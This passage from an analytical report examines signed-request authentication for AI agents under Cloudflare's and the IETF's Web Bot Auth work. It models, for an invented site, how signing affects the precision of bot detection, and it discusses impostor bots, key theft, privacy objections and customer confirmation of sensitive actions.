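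Companies have begun using the protocol before the standard is final. *Verify an AI Agent* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Perplexity, Common Crawl and several Google bots among the operators whose signatures Cloudflare can check. *web-bot-auth*, an independent explainer, says that Amazon's web firewall and the hosting company Vercel verify signatures, and that Google was experimenting with signing for one of its agents. PPC Land's *Cloudflare unveils registry format for bot and agent authentication* says Shopify and Visa have also implemented the protocol.

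In August 2025 Cloudflare created a separate category for signed agents, so that site owners could eventually set one rule for all of them. According to Lee, an agent qualifies if end users direct it, the platform it browses from signs its requests, and it follows Cloudflare's policy. The first members were OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, Block's open-source agent Goose, and the cloud browsers Browserbase and Anchor Browser.

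A list of adopters doesn't show how much traffic is signed. Arkose Labs found a verified identity in only 2.3% of legitimate agent sessions. DataDome's *The AI Traffic Report* estimates that 80% of AI agents do not identify themselves properly and that 80% of sites do not check.

### The gain in Case B

On the invented site, the detector flags 60,000 of the 300,000 benign agent sessions in Case B, or 20%. Suppose some of these agents start to sign their sessions, the site stops sending signed sessions to the detector, and no abuser uses a signed agent. If the detector would have flagged signed sessions at the same 20% rate, the number of benign agent sessions it flags falls in proportion to the share that are signed.

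| Agent sessions that are signed | Flags a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 72,450 | 12.4% |
| 50% | 42,450 | 21.2% |
| 80% | 24,450 | 36.8% |
| 95% | 15,450 | 58.3% |
| All | 12,450 | 72.3% |

Most of the gain in precision comes near full coverage. Signing the first half of the agent sessions adds 8.8 percentage points, and signing the last fifth adds 35.5. Even with 80% signed, the remaining agents produce 12,000 false positives a day, more than the 9,000 abusive sessions that the detector catches. (Precision ends above the original 64.5% because agents have replaced some of the people whom the detector used to flag wrongly.)

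Reviewers benefit sooner, because each additional percentage point of agent sessions that are signed removes 600 flags. Even so, the site's 100 reviewers can check 14,000 cases a day, so they could not handle the whole queue until about 97% of agent sessions were signed.

The benefit also depends on which agents sign. Suppose half the agents run in the cloud and the detector flags 35% of them, while the other half run on customers' computers and it flags 5%. The average is still 20%. Precision rises to 45.1% if only the cloud agents sign, but to 13.9% if only the local ones do. Signing is easier for cloud agents because their operator controls the machines, so partial coverage may help more than the table indicates.

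Signing would currently improve precision only slightly. Precision would be 12.7% if 2.3% of sessions were signed, which is Arkose's figure, and 14.9% if 20% were. One large agent that doesn't sign can also limit the improvement. If every agent except Muse signed, and Muse had the 59% share that HUMAN Security saw in October, precision would be only 18.8%.

If all benign agents sign but abusers also move 2,000 of their 10,000 sessions to signed agents, the detector's precision is 67.6%, still higher than before the agents came, but the site misses 2,800 abusive sessions a day instead of 1,000. Under the invented costs from the previous section, exempting signed agents and blocking the remaining flags is still cheaper than the best option in Case B as long as fewer than about 5,300 abusive sessions move, which would be 1.7% of signed sessions. The site can check the actual share by following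 up a random sample of signed sessions. If it finds no abuse in 200 of them, the true rate is below 1.5% at 95% confidence.

### What a signature leaves open

According to Meunier and Major, a valid signature proves that someone holding a key published at a particular location signed the request. It doesn't prove that the signer is trustworthy. An abuser can register a domain that resembles a known agent maker's, publish a key there and produce valid signatures, so each site needs its own list of trusted locations. If someone steals a trusted operator's private key, the operator can only remove the matching public key, and each site will keep accepting signatures made with the stolen key until it next refreshes its copy of the published keys.

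Even a trusted operator can have abusive customers. Prosopo's *Web Bot Auth* (2026), from a company that sells bot protection, argues that signing establishes an agent's identity but not its intent. The IETF group has left out end-user authentication, and Meunier and Major advise against keys tied to individuals because sites could use them for tracking. An honest shopper and someone testing stolen cards through the same agent will therefore have the same signature.

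Meunier and Major also suggest that sites limit each operator's request rate. Unless that limit is much higher than the one for a single visitor, it will recreate the problem of shared internet addresses. Sites also need separate limits for each customer account or payment card.

### Copied names

Abusers already exploit trust in well-known names. In February 2026, DataDome counted 16.4 million requests that falsely used the name of Meta-ExternalAgent, Meta's training crawler, and 7.9 million that posed as ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages for ChatGPT. PerplexityBot had the highest share of false requests, at almost 2.4%.

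Those rates are low, but they are averages across many sites and include only the impostors that DataDome caught. Attackers can concentrate on one site, as in the credential-stuffing attack that used a popular agent's name against a marketplace. According to a report quoted in National Mortgage News' *Bad bots are taking over the web. Banks are their top target*, much of the attack traffic under the name ByteSpider, a well-known crawler, comes from impostors. An operator who ranks bots by the abuse committed in their names may therefore blame the wrong company.

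DataDome sent requests with copied names to about 700,000 of the most visited websites, and most granted full access. That doesn't prove the sites trusted the names, because a site that lets everyone in would have responded the same way.

Fingerprint's survey of 300 US financial leaders suggests that firms overestimate their defences. Abu-Fadel reports that 79% had detected malicious bots posing as AI assistants or search crawlers. While 95% were confident that they could tell real assistants from impostors, only 45% said they detected and stopped impostors in real time. At least half were confident but did not report stopping impostors in real time. Some may recognise impostors later in their logs, which helps with audits but is too late to protect customers whose accounts were attacked. The survey counts firms, not requests, so it can't show how common impostors are.

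Signatures make impersonation harder, but a missing signature is difficult to interpret. SEON argues that an agent that claims to act for ChatGPT without a valid signature is an impostor. Meunier and Major maintain that a site can infer nothing about the sender from an unsigned request. Both can be right, because the agent in SEON's example also claims an identity. SEON's rule is safe only if the real operator signs all the traffic it sends under that name, so a site should confirm this before it blocks anything.

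### Agents in the customer's own browser

Wang and colleagues note that an agent running on the customer's computer can omit identification, in which case voluntary schemes don't cover it.

Signing is also harder for agents that run on customers' own devices. If a company puts the same private key in software on a million laptops, someone will extract it. Giving each laptop its own key avoids that but makes individual customers easy to track. The company could sign requests on its own servers, but it would then have to handle traffic that now goes straight from the customer to the shop. Block's Goose, which is designed to run locally, shows that makers of local agents are interested in signing, but Cloudflare defines a signed agent on the assumption that the browsing platform does the signing.

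### Gatekeeping and small developers

In *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, Nemethi considers signed requests the right long-term approach but objects to Cloudflare's implementation, in which Cloudflare decides which agents qualify and new agents must go through it. Crawlbase (2026), which sells web crawling and so has an interest in open access, notes that Cloudflare added signatures to its verified bots programme on July 1, 2025, the same day it began to block AI crawlers by default and launched a trial that lets sites charge them. Crawlbase expects the web to split into separate lanes for signed and unsigned requests.

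The protocol partly addresses this by letting a developer publish a key on any domain without asking permission, and letting a site check that key without a prior relationship. Free signing software exists in several programming languages. The IETF group's charter also directs it to avoid architectural bottlenecks.

Small developers need recognition more than a signature, because a new agent can sign correctly on its first day and still be unknown to every site. Most sites will probably rely on a list that someone else keeps. In a June 2026 version of the draft, Meunier and Major acknowledged that public lists raise the question of who controls them. Cloudflare's proposed registry format would help sites find the keys of thousands of small agents, according to PPC Land, but sites would still have to decide which agents to trust.

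This also matters to the invented site, because if large companies run 80% of its agent sessions and it recognises only those companies' agents, its detector's precision stays at 36.8%.

Privacy is a separate objection. According to the minutes of a November IETF meeting (IETF, 2025), Eric Rescorla, a long-time contributor to internet security standards, wanted to protect anonymous browsing and to focus on high bot traffic instead of telling individual bots apart. Another participant expected the overall effect on the web to be negative. Martin Thomson saw the purpose of identification as reputation, which would let sites offer some bots better service.

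Rescorla and Barnes (2026) have since proposed an alternative in *Anonymous Bot Authentication*. Their system lets a site distinguish wanted from unwanted traffic and limit the rate of traffic without linking a request to a particular sender. That would suit a site that only wants to control load, but a site that investigates fraud could no longer group suspicious sessions by operator or complain to the operator about one of its customers.

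### Checking the action

A site can also protect the steps where abuse causes damage, whether a person or a program takes them. These include payments, changes to where money goes, and changes to the password, email address or phone number that control an account. Cequence recommended this after the marketplace attack.

SEON lists evidence that still works when an agent fills in the form. One device or identifier that tries many cards in a short time, with rising amounts, suggests card testing. A three-day-old email address with an internet phone number is risky at a $400 checkout, whether a person or an agent typed it in. SEON also lists device history and IP address, but both are less useful when the agent runs in the cloud. The customer's account, contact details and payment history are more reliable, although a genuine new customer may have little history.

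To compare this approach with signing, suppose the invented site stops acting on flags and asks customers to confirm every sensitive step in their own account. One in seven benign agent sessions and one in twenty human ones reach such a step, for about 77,400 confirmations a day. If one customer in twenty doesn't respond, and each lost customer costs $20, a confirmation costs $1 on average. If confirmations prevent 80% of the loss from abuse, the remaining 20% costs $100,000 a day, for a total of about $177,000 a day.

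The cheapest response to flags in Case B was to limit what flagged sessions could do, which costs about $357,000 a day, including the abuse that the detector misses. Exempting signed agents and blocking the remaining flags would cost less than confirmations only if more than 95% of agent sessions were signed and no abuser used a signed agent. If every agent session were signed, this approach would cost $119,000 a day. The result depends on invented costs, but confirmations don't require the site to know which visitors are agents.

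Purchase confirmations would interrupt about 34,500 legitimate human sessions a day, seven times as many as the site's detector wrongly flagged before the agents came. The site could reduce these interruptions by skipping the confirmation when a purchase falls within the limits of a scoped token, since the customer has already approved it. Confirmations also would not stop scraping or password guessing at the login page, so the site would still need a detector for those.

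For the riskiest steps, Security Today (2026) argues for cryptographic proof that the customer's authorised device is present, using a key stored in secure hardware such as a phone's eSIM, the built-in chip that replaces a SIM card. An agent in the cloud could then prepare a transfer but not approve it alone. A thief could still persuade the customer to press "approve" without stealing the key, so the article's claim that social engineering can't bypass such a check is too strong.
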